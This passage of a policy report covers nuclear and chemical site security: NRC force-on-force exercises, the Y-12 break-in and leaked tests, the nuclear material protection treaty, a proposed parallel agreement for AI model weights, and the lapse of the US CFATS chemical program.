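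GAO auditors also found a leak at a mock attack they observed, where a lapse in protecting the scenario may have let the guards perform better than they otherwise would have. This evidence suggests that advance knowledge is more likely to spoil a test than attackers losing on purpose, because only one person has to leak the plan. It doesn't prove that Wackenhut's attackers ever lost on purpose.

### The move to exercises run by the plants

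The NRC is now giving plants more control over the exercises. In an April decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners let licensees take a larger part in writing scenarios and told staff to treat exercises as chances to learn and correct weaknesses. In the current cycle, which ends in 2028, the NRC will run one exercise at each site and observe another run by the licensee. After that, it will only observe one licensee-run exercise.

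The NRC's staff had wanted two exercises per inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. A second exercise also makes it more likely that an inspection will expose a weakness. If a plant's guards would lose one attack in five, they would win a single exercise 80 percent of the time but win two in a row only 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), assuming the results are independent.

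The staff also proposed dropping the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they said had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. People may well admit mistakes more readily when they are not graded. But the staff expected the NRC to stop formally judging outcomes, so Congress would no longer get a count of failures like the one for 2025.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the overhaul of security inspections as a whole will use about half the resources needed before, and the agency will keep the right to review and approve scenarios. Lyman considers the later move to observation legally dubious. He notes that the industry proposed much the same thing before September 2001, and that David Orrik, who then led the NRC's exercises, called that proposal a rubber stamp.

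The strongest objection comes from the NRC's own account of how it controls conflicts of interest. The NRC says it uses independent attackers, standardized laser gear and scenarios written by the agency, but none of these when it observes a licensee's exercise. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028. Unless the plan includes replacements for these controls, the plants will be designing the tests of their own security.

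### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It is a government site that the NRC does not license. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE), oversees the contractors who run it. In 2012, B&W Y-12 operated the site and its alarms and cameras, while WSI-Oak Ridge, also known as Wackenhut, provided the guards. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

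Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the uranium. They defaced the building with spray paint and blood and beat on its wall with a hammer. They didn't get inside, so the break-in did not test the building's own defenses.

The alarms went off, but the guards handled them badly, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). One guard inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which site rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders, but the guard did not notice them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the intruders hammering thought it was maintenance work, because workers often turned up at night without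 warning.

Nobody promptly sent a guard to investigate. The guard who eventually drove over stayed in his vehicle answering a phone call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw a weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. A feature on another device would probably have exposed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone, but it was broken. Nobody knew for how long, because technicians testing the equipment only checked that it sent a signal.

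DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12, unlike NNSA's Pantex plant in Texas, did not classify its cameras as critical, so their repairs could wait. Maintenance workers were also busy installing new security systems, and the repair backlog grew. The site relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look when an alarm sounded near a broken camera. Two federal officials said they could not press the contractor to make repairs while such measures were in place, and one said the measures could become permanent. Frequent false alarms may also have made the guards complacent.

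### Why the reviews missed it

Federal managers had sent headquarters favorable quarterly reports on Y-12 since at least 2010, but they based these reports on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then used the reports to give the contractors high ratings. Both the contractors and the government received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults.

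A DOE office had reviewed the site in May 2012, two months before the break-in, and found a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute this but noted that the review covered only the alarm system. Detection also depends on guards confirming the alarms. In a hypothetical example, if sensors pick up 95 percent of intruders but guards correctly assess only half of the alarms, the probability of detection is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent, even though the alarm system would pass its review.

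An unannounced test on an ordinary night could have exposed many of these faults by showing whether guards looked at the screen, went outside and treated hammering on the wall as suspicious. But a test announced weeks ahead might have missed them, because the site would have had time to repair the camera and tell the guards to watch for intruders.

Split responsibility made matters worse. One company managed the cameras and another employed the guards who relied on them, and guards often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it. After the break-in, NNSA placed the guard force under the operating contractor and asked the contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. The first guard to respond lost his job, although POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle* argued that he was the only one who had done his duty.

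### Guards who saw the test first

A month after the break-in, DOE sent inspectors to examine all of Y-12's security. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test for guards, with the answers, in a guard official's patrol vehicle.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had emailed it to the operating contractor so that the contractor could check its accuracy. The contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, who passed it to two officers. One of them announced at a daily meeting that he had revised "job knowledge questions" and emailed them to the shift captains, who sent them further down the ranks. The document's heading identified it as a test, but supervisors said they had not noticed.

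Everyone at the guard company denied any intent to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but found the denials hard to believe. In one version of an email, the officer who spread the questions warned that a guard should not have them "in hand during an audit". Another version lacked that warning. The officer said he had deleted it from a copy, decided not to use the copy, and then submitted it by mistake. The company fired him.

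The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) describes an earlier such case at the site, involving four mock attacks in June 2003. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but the guards won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious, and two of the guards turned out to have watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The manager had reason to ask questions only because he could compare the results with a forecast.

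The inspector general then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, and several described tricks going back to the mid-1980s:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, or had someone follow the attackers as they toured the site beforehand.
- Guards parked trucks where they would provide cover.
- Guards took the batteries out of their laser gear, or covered its sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, so that it would not register hits.
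- Managers replaced weaker guards with better ones, or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby.

No documents confirmed these accounts, and two employees named by witnesses denied leaking information. But the inspector general found the witnesses credible, and a Wackenhut official had admitted that standby guards had been used. The company said it had since changed its procedure so that guards started an exercise from wherever they were. This prevents managers from bringing in extra guards at the last minute, but managers could still tell the guards on duty what to expect.

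The inspector general and NNSA disagreed about the cause of the 2012 leak. NNSA blamed a contractor official who had abused a position of trust. The inspector general thought the more basic problem was that DOE's inspectors had needed the contractor's help. Federal security officials at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to check the test questions themselves, so the department had to show them to the contractor being tested.

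## The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material

The US government could send inspectors to Y-12 because it owns the site, but it has no power to inspect a foreign reactor, even though thieves could use uranium stolen there to attack an American city. Governments have dealt with part of this problem through the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in February 1987, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CPPNM and Amendment*. A major amendment took effect in 2016.

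### Shipments between countries

The original treaty sets security standards only for civilian material in international transport, from when it leaves the sender's site until it reaches the receiver's. Governments accepted common rules for shipments that crossed their borders but kept control over security at home.

Transport is a weak point. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) gives figures from the agency's database of incidents that governments report. Of 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and 55 percent of the thefts happened during authorized transport. Owners usually did not get the stolen material back. But the database also includes radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which the convention does not cover, so these figures don't show how often anyone steals material for a bomb.

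The required protection depends on the category of the material. The Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1979) reproduces the treaty with its two annexes, which set these main thresholds and the protection for material in storage during a journey:

| Category | Plutonium | U-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | Protection in storage |
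|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Category II measures, plus access only for people whose trustworthiness someone has checked, and guards in close contact with response forces |
| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and a limited number of controlled entrances |
| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

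While Category I material is moving, escorts must also watch it constantly and stay in close contact with response forces.

The NRC uses the same thresholds as the treaty for Category I, but the treaty has no formula for adding up the different materials in a mixture. The earlier example of 2,000 grams of U-235 and 1,300 grams of plutonium falls into Category I under the NRC's formula. On a plain reading of the treaty's table, each material would fall into Category II.

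A state may also move some used reactor fuel down one category while the fuel's radiation exceeds 100 rads per hour at one meter. That radiation makes the fuel harder to steal, because a thief standing that close without shielding could receive a fatal dose within several hours.

Members of the treaty may not export nuclear material, or import it from a non-member, without assurances that it will have the required protection in transit. Countries outside the treaty therefore also have to meet the transport standard if they want to trade nuclear material with members.

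### Prosecute or extradite

The criminal provisions apply to civilian material inside a country as well as in transit. Each member must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, embezzle it, obtain it by fraud or demand it with threats. Unauthorized possession or use must also be a crime if it causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage to property. Members must also criminalize certain threats and attempts, and taking part in any of the offenses.

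Suppose a citizen of one member state steals plutonium in a second and flees to a third. The first two states must have laws that let them try the thief. The third must either extradite the thief or send the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever", though it does not have to secure a conviction. If its law allows extradition only under a treaty and it has no such treaty with the country requesting extradition, it may use the convention as the legal basis.

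Members must also name a contact point for emergencies, warn any other country that seems affected by a theft, and help recover the material when asked. They must share evidence for prosecutions. But no member has to hand over information that would endanger its security or the protection of its material.

### The 2005 Amendment

Nuclear material spends most of its time in reactors, factories and storage sites, where the original treaty set no standard of protection. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) describes how governments filled this gap. The agency's director general convened experts in 1999 to discuss whether the convention needed revising, and in May 2001 they concluded that international protection clearly needed strengthening. A drafting group reported in March 2003. Austria and 24 other states proposed a text in 2004,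 and a conference in Vienna adopted the amendment by consensus on July 8, 2005.

The amendment could take effect only after two-thirds of the convention's members had ratified it. Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* describes slow progress until President Obama launched a nuclear security initiative in 2009, which led to a series of summits. An undated count by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists 142 states in the convention, only 35 of which had accepted the amendment. By autumn 2016, 104 of 153 members had accepted it, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization. The growth in membership had also raised the number of ratifications needed from 95 to 102.

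The amendment took effect on May 8, 2016, about 17 years after the discussions began. It binds only the states that ratified it, so some members of the convention still have no treaty duty to guard material at home.

States that ratified the amendment must protect civilian nuclear material from theft wherever they use, store or move it. They must be able to find and recover missing material quickly, protect nuclear facilities from sabotage, and limit the radiation if sabotage succeeds. The treaty still excludes military material, so the amendment would not have applied to the weapons uranium at Y-12. It also does not govern what armed forces do in a war where the law of armed conflict applies. In *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), the European Union told the IAEA's board that Russia's war against Ukraine continued to jeopardize nuclear security, and again asked for a paper on how security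 guidance should work in armed conflict.

### The twelve principles

The amendment lists twelve Fundamental Principles, which states must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The Stimson Center singled out that phrase as a concern. The phrase lets each government decide how much security it can reasonably demand, much as the NRC decides what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to fight.

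Under the first principle, a country's government is entirely responsible for physical protection within the country. A related principle gives operators the prime responsibility for carrying it out. The two principles are compatible because the government answers to other countries for having a working system, and operators answer to the government for the security of their sites.

Each government needs a system of licensing, inspection and effective sanctions, and an authority with enough legal power, expertise, money and staff to run it. The government must also take steps to keep that authority independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until Congress split the agency and gave regulation to the NRC.

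Four other principles concern the protection itself:

- **Threat:** a state bases its requirements on its own current evaluation of the threat.
- **Graded approach:** besides the potential harm, the state considers how attractive the material is to thieves.
- **Defense in depth:** a thief has to get past several layers of protection, which include people and procedures as well as walls.
- **Confidentiality:** the state sets rules to protect information that could help an attacker.

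The remaining principles cover responsibility during international transport, security culture (whether staff take security seriously), quality assurance, and contingency plans.

These statements are too brief for a regulator to run an inspection from them. The IAEA gives more detail in its recommendations, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. Under the recommendations, an operator writes a security plan as part of its license application, and the regulator approves the plan and makes it a condition of the license. The government uses a design-basis threat to set requirements against theft of Category I material. Operators combine layers with grading by keeping Category III material in a limited-access area, Category II in a better-guarded protected area, and Category I in an inner area within the protected area.

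The preamble to the amended treaty mentions such recommendations as a source of guidance but does not make them binding. A country can make them binding by writing them into its own law. Revision 5 dates from 2011 and was the first update after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). A second update is under way, and the IAEA held two expert meetings on it in spring 2025.

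### No common threat and no right to inspect

Each state evaluates its own threat, so two neighbors with identical stocks of plutonium may prepare their guards for attacks of very different sizes, and neither has to tell the other what it assumed. There are good reasons for this, since a country with an armed insurgency faces a different danger from a peaceful one, and explaining a threat assessment can reveal secret intelligence. But a thief who can choose between countries will prefer the one that planned for the weaker attack.

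The convention gives neither the IAEA nor other members a right to inspect a country's security. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites under separate agreements to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The convention requires each member to tell the agency what laws it has passed to carry out the convention.

A member that thinks another is breaking the treaty can ask for consultations, then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Members may opt out of both procedures when they join, and some have done so, according to the NTI, a US nuclear security organization.

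### Inspection by invitation

The closest equivalent to an international inspection is the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends teams of foreign experts to countries that ask for advice. The host country chooses from five modules, which cover national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material and computer security. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) reports that the agency is developing a sixth, on how sites account for and control their nuclear material.

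The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and the hundredth went to Zambia in 2023. More than 60 countries have hosted one. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records five more missions between July 2024 and June 2025, which brings the total to at least 105.

According to the IAEA, 60 of the first 100 missions took place in Europe and only two in North America. Twenty-two were follow-ups to check whether the host had acted on earlier advice, so at most 28 percent of the 78 initial missions had received a follow-up by then. The convention sets no penalty for ignoring the recommendations, and a country can avoid a follow-up by not requesting one.

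The missions' findings are confidential. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices from the missions, now more than 500, but only officials designated by their governments can use it. It contains only positive observations that hosts agreed to share. The IAEA credits the missions with tangible improvements in security. It may well be right, since confidentiality lets a government admit a weakness to visiting experts without making it public. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking how many weaknesses remain.

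The parties to the amended convention first met to review it in Vienna in 2022 and will meet there again in April 2027. They can discuss whether it is still adequate, but they do not grade one another's security. Membership is still growing slowly. In the year to June 2025, Liberia joined both the convention and the amendment, and Mongolia ratified the amendment. In its 2026 statement, the EU warned of a significant funding shortfall in parts of the IAEA's nuclear security work.

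### AI as a tool for nuclear thieves

Researchers at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) have begun to connect nuclear security with AI, though mainly to protect nuclear sites. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) examines how frontier models could help someone steal Category I material or sabotage a plant. The paper grew out of two online meetings and other consultations between nuclear security experts and AI developers in the second half of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded these discussions.

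The experts worried most that a model could combine large amounts of public information. Licensing applications, environmental reviews, court files and satellite images may each disclose little about a plant, but a model could use them together to infer its layout, find weak points and fill in blacked-out passages. It might also use documents about another plant of the same design. The experts expected models to help most with choosing a target and planning the attack. To attack the most dangerous sites, people would probably still have to get inside. Some experts doubted how much of this was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. According to the paper, the answer would probably change as models improved.

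Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the AI and nuclear fields should share responsibility, but that most of the work will fall to the nuclear side. Developers cannot foresee every misuse at every kind of plant, partly because plants keep their details secret, and anyone can disable the safeguards on a model with open weights. The argument is sound, because a nuclear site has to defend itself against models whose developers never joined the discussion, though the conclusion is also convenient for the association that paid for the meetings. They recommend regular informal meetings between the two fields, better control of sensitive data, and security planning that covers physical and computer attacks together. An earlier VCDNP paper, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, similarly advised governments to include AI in their national threat assessments.

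The paper's point about open weights also applies to stolen ones, so a model stolen from an AI developer could help someone plan a theft from a nuclear site.

### A comparable agreement on model weights

Neither VCDNP paper proposes a treaty to protect model weights. But governments that wanted one could adapt much of the nuclear convention:

| In the nuclear convention | Possible version for weights | Main difficulty |
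|---|---|---|
| Theft of material is a crime | Unauthorized copying of protected weights is a crime | The owner still has the file, so ordinary theft laws may not apply |
| Members prosecute or extradite suspects | The same | A government is unlikely to prosecute its own spies |
| Members warn one another and return stolen material | Members warn one another and help find and delete copies | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
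| Members export only with assurances of protection | Members let developers send weights to foreign data centers only with such assurances | A file can cross a border without passing a customs post |
| Categories depend largely on mass | Categories depend on what a model can do | A file has no mass to measure, and experts may disagree about a model's abilities |

The criminal provisions would be the easiest to adapt because they concern what people do, and an employee who flees abroad with a copied file can be arrested like any other suspect. The drafters would have to define protected weights so that downloading a model its developer had published was not a crime. The nuclear convention requires proof that possession was likely to injure someone, but the drafters would probably want to ban buying or using stolen weights without requiring such proof.

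The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, already requires its members to outlaw breaking into computers. An agreement on model weights would add more in cases where an insider had permission to open a file but not to copy it, and in countries that have not joined the treaty.

Governments' interests are a bigger obstacle to a similar treaty for model weights than definitions are. Nearly every government wants to keep plutonium away from terrorists, and one that already makes its own has little reason to steal more. But a government with a capable intelligence service might gain a lot from a rival's model weights. It could sign the treaty, help catch criminals, and still keep the weights its own spies had copied. The treaty would therefore be more useful against criminals and dishonest employees than against intelligence services, which are the hardest thieves to keep out.

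The principles for domestic regulation would transfer fairly well to AI. A government could require developers to write security plans and give an authority the power to inspect them, whatever other countries did. In the sketch by Mitch and colleagues, the AI security regulator would belong to the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Under the nuclear principle of independence, the government would have to make that regulator effectively independent of the officials who promote the AI industry.

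Letting each country decide what threat its sites must defend against would be risky. A developer may run the same model in data centers in several countries, and a thief needs a copy from only one of them. If one country requires protection only against ordinary criminals, strict rules elsewhere won't protect the copy held there. Countries could instead agree on a minimum threat that every site holding protected weights must defend against, which would go further than the nuclear convention.

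Voluntary peer review would be easier to agree on than compulsory foreign inspection, but it would still require more trust than nuclear peer review does. A foreign expert who learns of a flaw in a developer's network might be able to pass it to hackers at home, whereas exploiting a gap in a nuclear plant's fence requires sending people there. Allied governments could start by reviewing one another's developers and letting each host choose the reviewers and the subjects, as IPPAS lets hosts choose modules.

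The amendment took 17 years, which would be far too slow for AI. The original convention suggests a more practical order. Governments first agreed on which acts to treat as crimes, how to cooperate and how to protect shipments, and took up domestic security later. A first agreement on model weights could cover crimes, emergency contacts and transfers to foreign data centers, while each government wrote its own rules for domestic developers.

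## US chemical sites: security plans from 2007 to the lapse of 2023

Few companies hold enough nuclear material for a bomb, but thousands hold dangerous chemicals, most of which have ordinary uses. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, bleaches paper and hair. Terrorists have also made explosives from it, including for attacks in Brussels, Manchester and Colombo, according to a flyer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

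In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate security at high-risk chemical sites. The department's program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), began in 2007. CISA, a DHS agency, was running it when Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023.

### From a delivery of chlorine to an approved plan

DHS's *Appendix A to Part 27* lists 322 "chemicals of interest" and the quantities at which a site had to report them while the program was in force. The theft threshold is 500 pounds for chlorine and 400 pounds for hydrogen peroxide of at least 35 percent strength. A distributor with 1,500 pounds of chlorine (ten 150-pound cylinders) and 2,000 pounds of 50 percent hydrogen peroxide (four 500-pound drums) would have had to report both.

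The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* sets out the steps that followed:

| Step | Who took it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Online screening form, the "Top-Screen" | Distributor | 60 days after getting the chemicals |
| Decision on whether the site is high-risk, and a preliminary tier | DHS | None |
| Security vulnerability assessment | Distributor | 90 days after notice from DHS |
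| Final tier, from 1 (highest risk) to 4 | DHS | None |
| Site security plan | Distributor | 120 days after notice from DHS |
| Letter of authorization, if the plan looks adequate on paper | DHS | None |
| Authorization inspection, then a letter of approval | DHS | None |
| Audit of its own compliance | Distributor | Every year |
| New Top-Screen | Distributor | About two years after approval in tiers 1 and 2, three in tiers 3 and 4 |

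The distributor had to submit the Top-Screen form however briefly it held the chlorine. If it did not, DHS could presume that the site was high-risk and order it to report.

For most sites, the process ended with the form. By January 2013, DHS had screened about 40,000 sites and classed about 4,400 as high-risk, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, an audit published that April. Of the 3,495 sites with a final tier, 117 were in tier 1 and 1,932 were in tier 4.

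The distributor's vulnerability assessment had to identify what an attacker might want, describe threats from outsiders, insiders and the two working together, and judge how well existing measures would protect against those threats. The distributor might have found that the cylinders stood in an open yard and that drivers collected orders without showing identification. Its security plan then had to address each weakness, perhaps with a locked cage, an alarm and a check on new customers.

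Inspectors normally gave 24 hours' notice of a visit but could come unannounced in urgent cases, so a site had little time to repair a broken camera. They examined equipment and records and interviewed people. The rule required sites to hold training and drills, but it provided for nothing like the NRC's force-on-force exercises.

After approval, inspectors returned to check whether the distributor was following its plan. If it was not, DHS could order it to correct the faults. A company that disobeyed the order faced a fine of up to $41,093 a day (the figure still printed in the rule) or an order to stop operating.

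### Theft and release

Terrorists could blow up the chlorine cylinders where they stood and poison the neighbors, or steal them and release the gas somewhere else. DHS treated theft and release as separate security issues with different thresholds. These examples come from Appendix A and from a fact sheet, CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*:

| Chemical | Release threshold | Theft threshold |
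|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 2,500 lb | 500 lb |
| Sulfur dioxide (anhydrous) | 5,000 lb | 500 lb |
| Nitric acid | 15,000 lb | 400 lb |
| Hydrogen peroxide | None | 400 lb |
| Butane | 10,000 lb | None |
| Nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon | None | 100 g |

Where a chemical has thresholds for both theft and release, the one for theft is lower. This makes sense because a thief can carry a small amount to a crowded place, while a release at the site has to be large to reach many people. Each threshold also has a minimum concentration. For chlorine, for example, it is 1 percent for release and 9.77 percent for theft.

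Only chemicals in portable packaging, such as drums and cylinders, counted toward the theft threshold, so chlorine in a fixed tank counted only toward the release threshold. A site had to add together its stocks of the most dangerous chemical weapons, so 60 grams of one and 50 grams of another would have exceeded the 100-gram limit. The distributor's 1,500 pounds of chlorine fell short of the release threshold, but doubling its order to 20 cylinders would have brought the total to 3,000 pounds, enough to add release as a second security issue.

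DHS also estimated the risks of release and theft differently. Its release model calculated the danger to people around the site, so a remote location lowered the score. For theft, DHS assumed that the thief would use the chemical in the most harmful way at an unspecified place, so being in a small town did not lower a distributor's score. A third model covered sabotage, mainly with chemicals that give off toxic gas when mixed with water. About 90 percent of the sites with a final tier in January 2013 had that tier because of the risk of theft or diversion. Model weights pose the same kind of risk, since the location of a developer's servers has little to do with where a thief would use a copy.

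### Eighteen standards and no compulsory fence

Each plan had to meet 18 performance standards, to a level that depended on the site's tier:

| Subject | Standards |
|---|---|
| Keeping attackers away | Secure the perimeter; secure critical assets; screen people and vehicles; deter, detect and delay an attack |
| Protecting chemicals and equipment | Monitor shipping, receipt and storage; deter theft or diversion; deter insider sabotage; deter cyber sabotage |
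| Being ready | Plan the response with local police and emergency services; keep alarms and communications working; train and hold drills; add protection when the threat rises; address threats specific to the site |
| People | Check backgrounds, including for terrorist ties; put named officials in charge |
| Reports and records | Report serious incidents; investigate incidents and suspicious activity; keep records |

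Under the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2021), DHS had to reject a plan that failed to meet the standards, but it could not reject one because of "the presence or absence of a particular security measure". A reviewer who worried about the distributor's yard had to explain how the plan fell short, for instance because someone could reach the cylinders unnoticed, and could not demand a fence. The distributor could respond with a fence, an indoor cage or a smaller stock.

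This protected companies from arbitrary demands but made the reviewers' job harder, because some standards were very general. The whole standard on theft was to "deter theft or diversion of potentially dangerous chemicals". The rule listed forms of attack that a plan might have to address, such as vehicle bombs and ground assault, but nothing in it was as specific as the NRC's design-basis threat. Each company described the threats it faced, and DHS had to notice if the description understated them.

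In 2014 Congress let lower-risk sites, those in tiers 3 and 4, certify their own security plans under penalty of perjury. A site that chose this option had to follow a list of specific measures from DHS or explain why it had departed from the list. DHS had 100 days to object if the plan was plainly deficient, and could still inspect the site. About 85 percent of the sites with a final tier in 2013 were in those two tiers, so most sites in the program could choose this simpler set of prescriptive rules.

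The standard on computers dealt mainly with hackers who might take over the systems that control a chemical process, though it also covered business systems, which a thief could use to send a delivery to a false address. In 2020 the GAO found that DHS had not updated its guidance on this standard for more than ten years. Guidance on meeting a performance standard has to change as hackers' methods change, even though the standard itself can stay the same. CISA was preparing stronger physical and computer requirements when the program lapsed, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), a blog post by the agency's head of chemical security.

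### More than five years without an approved plan

DHS published the rule in April 2007 but did not begin telling sites that it had approved their plans until December 2012. By then it had devoted about $442 million to the program. An internal memorandum from November 2011 described staff who lacked the right skills and an overcomplicated process for reviewing plans. It also said DHS did not yet have a process for inspecting sites after approval.

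In April 2013, GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to clear the backlog of plan reviews and visits. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported that DHS approved an average of 40 plans a month between October 2012 and May 2014. At that rate, approving plans for 3,495 sites would take just over seven years.

The pace then improved, though more for authorizations than for inspections. In the last eight months of that period, DHS authorized an average of 104 plans a month but approved only 53, so the queue for inspections grew by about 50 plans a month. DHS had approved 348 sites by November 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2013), and 900 by the time of a later edition.

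According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2015), by July 2015 the GAO expected DHS to clear the backlog the following year, although inspectors had made only 83 compliance inspections of sites with approved plans. The GAO reported in 2018 that the backlog was gone. An AI regulator could repeat the mistake of setting deadlines for companies before it has staff who can judge their submissions.

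The 2013 audit also found faults in the tiers. DHS had discovered wrong data in its release model, and in June 2011 it moved about 250 sites to lower tiers. About 100 of those sites then left the program. Some companies had therefore spent money on security because of the government's mistake. DHS later found that the model had ignored the surrounding population at about 150 sites in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The tiers also did not account for each site's vulnerability or the economic damage an attack might cause.

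By 2023 the program was working much better. CISA averaged 160 inspections a month, enough to visit each of about 3,200 high-risk sites every 20 months. Murray wrote that more than a third of inspections found security gaps, which the sites then had to fix. The problems included missing background checks and alarm systems that nobody monitored, according to GAO's September 2026 audit, *Chemical Security*.

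Murray was arguing for the program's renewal and did not say how serious the gaps were. Still, inspectors were finding faults at sites that had been in the program for years, which is good evidence that companies do not keep up their security on their own. It is harder to tell whether the program prevented any thefts. The GAO tried to examine the old inspection data for its 2026 audit, but CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could use.

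### The plant that had not reported

On April 17, 2013, a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The depot stored many tons of fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate, far more than the theft threshold of 2,000 pounds. But its owner had never filed a Top-Screen, so DHS had never assessed the site.

A security plan might not have prevented the disaster, since locks and guards do little to make a building less flammable. But the explosion exposed the program's dependence on companies to report themselves. The owner had reported the ammonium nitrate to Texas authorities under a different law, so DHS could have found the omission by comparing its list with the state's.

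Frontier developers would be easier to find than fertilizer depots, but a regulator might still have to rely on developers to disclose powerful models they use only internally.

### Cutting the hazard to leave the program

A distributor that wanted to avoid these requirements could keep smaller or more dilute stocks. If it kept two cylinders of chlorine instead of ten, and sold peroxide at 30 percent strength instead of 50, neither stock would reach its threshold. It could then ask DHS to reconsider its status, and DHS had 45 days to answer.

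In the House debate on renewing the program, Representative Donald Payne of New Jersey said that some sites had reduced their risk so much that the program no longer covered them (Congressional Record, *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023*, 2023). He credited the program with cutting the number of high-risk sites from more than 7,000 to fewer than 3,500.

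That fall is too large to attribute only to sites reducing their chemical holdings. DHS removed about 100 sites when it corrected its model, and others presumably closed or changed their business for unrelated reasons. Payne did not say how many sites had cut their holdings to leave the program.

When a company holds less chlorine, a thief has less to steal and the regulator no longer has to inspect its security. This may be the best result a security program can achieve. But a company can also get below a threshold without making anyone safer, for example by splitting its stock between two warehouses or by taking smaller, more frequent deliveries, which put more trucks on the road.

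AI developers would have similar choices. A developer could delete copies of model weights it no longer needed, leaving fewer places to steal them from. It could also train a model with slightly less computing power than a legal threshold and get nearly the same abilities. A regulator should want to reward the first choice without encouraging the second, but a threshold based on computing power alone encourages developers to train just below it and does not reward them for deleting copies.

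### How the authority expired

CFATS began under a clause in a spending act and never had permanent authority. In 2014 the House passed a bill with no end date for the program, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the law Congress enacted had one. By 2023 Congress had extended the program four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In early 2019 the program had come within weeks of expiring.

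In July 2023 a House committee voted unanimously to extend the program for two more years. Democrats had proposed ten amendments, on subjects such as training for inspectors and information for emergency services. Payne said that Republicans agreed with much of their substance but rejected them for fear that any change would complicate passage in the Senate. The House then approved the extension without amendments by 409 votes to 1.

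On July 26, just before the Senate's recess, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked an attempt to pass the bill through a quick procedure (Axios, 2023). A single senator can stop that procedure by objecting. The program's authority expired on July 28.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), Paul argued that the program burdened businesses, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies. On duplication, he cited a 2021 GAO comparison of CFATS with eight other federal programs, which found that six had requirements that could overlap with CFATS at certain sites.

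The programs did overlap, but the GAO had also found gaps. For example, the law exempted public water systems, so the distributor needed a security plan for its chlorine while a waterworks that bought the same cylinders did not. The overlap and the gaps are reasons to coordinate the programs, but not strong reasons to end the only one that focused on terrorism at chemical sites.

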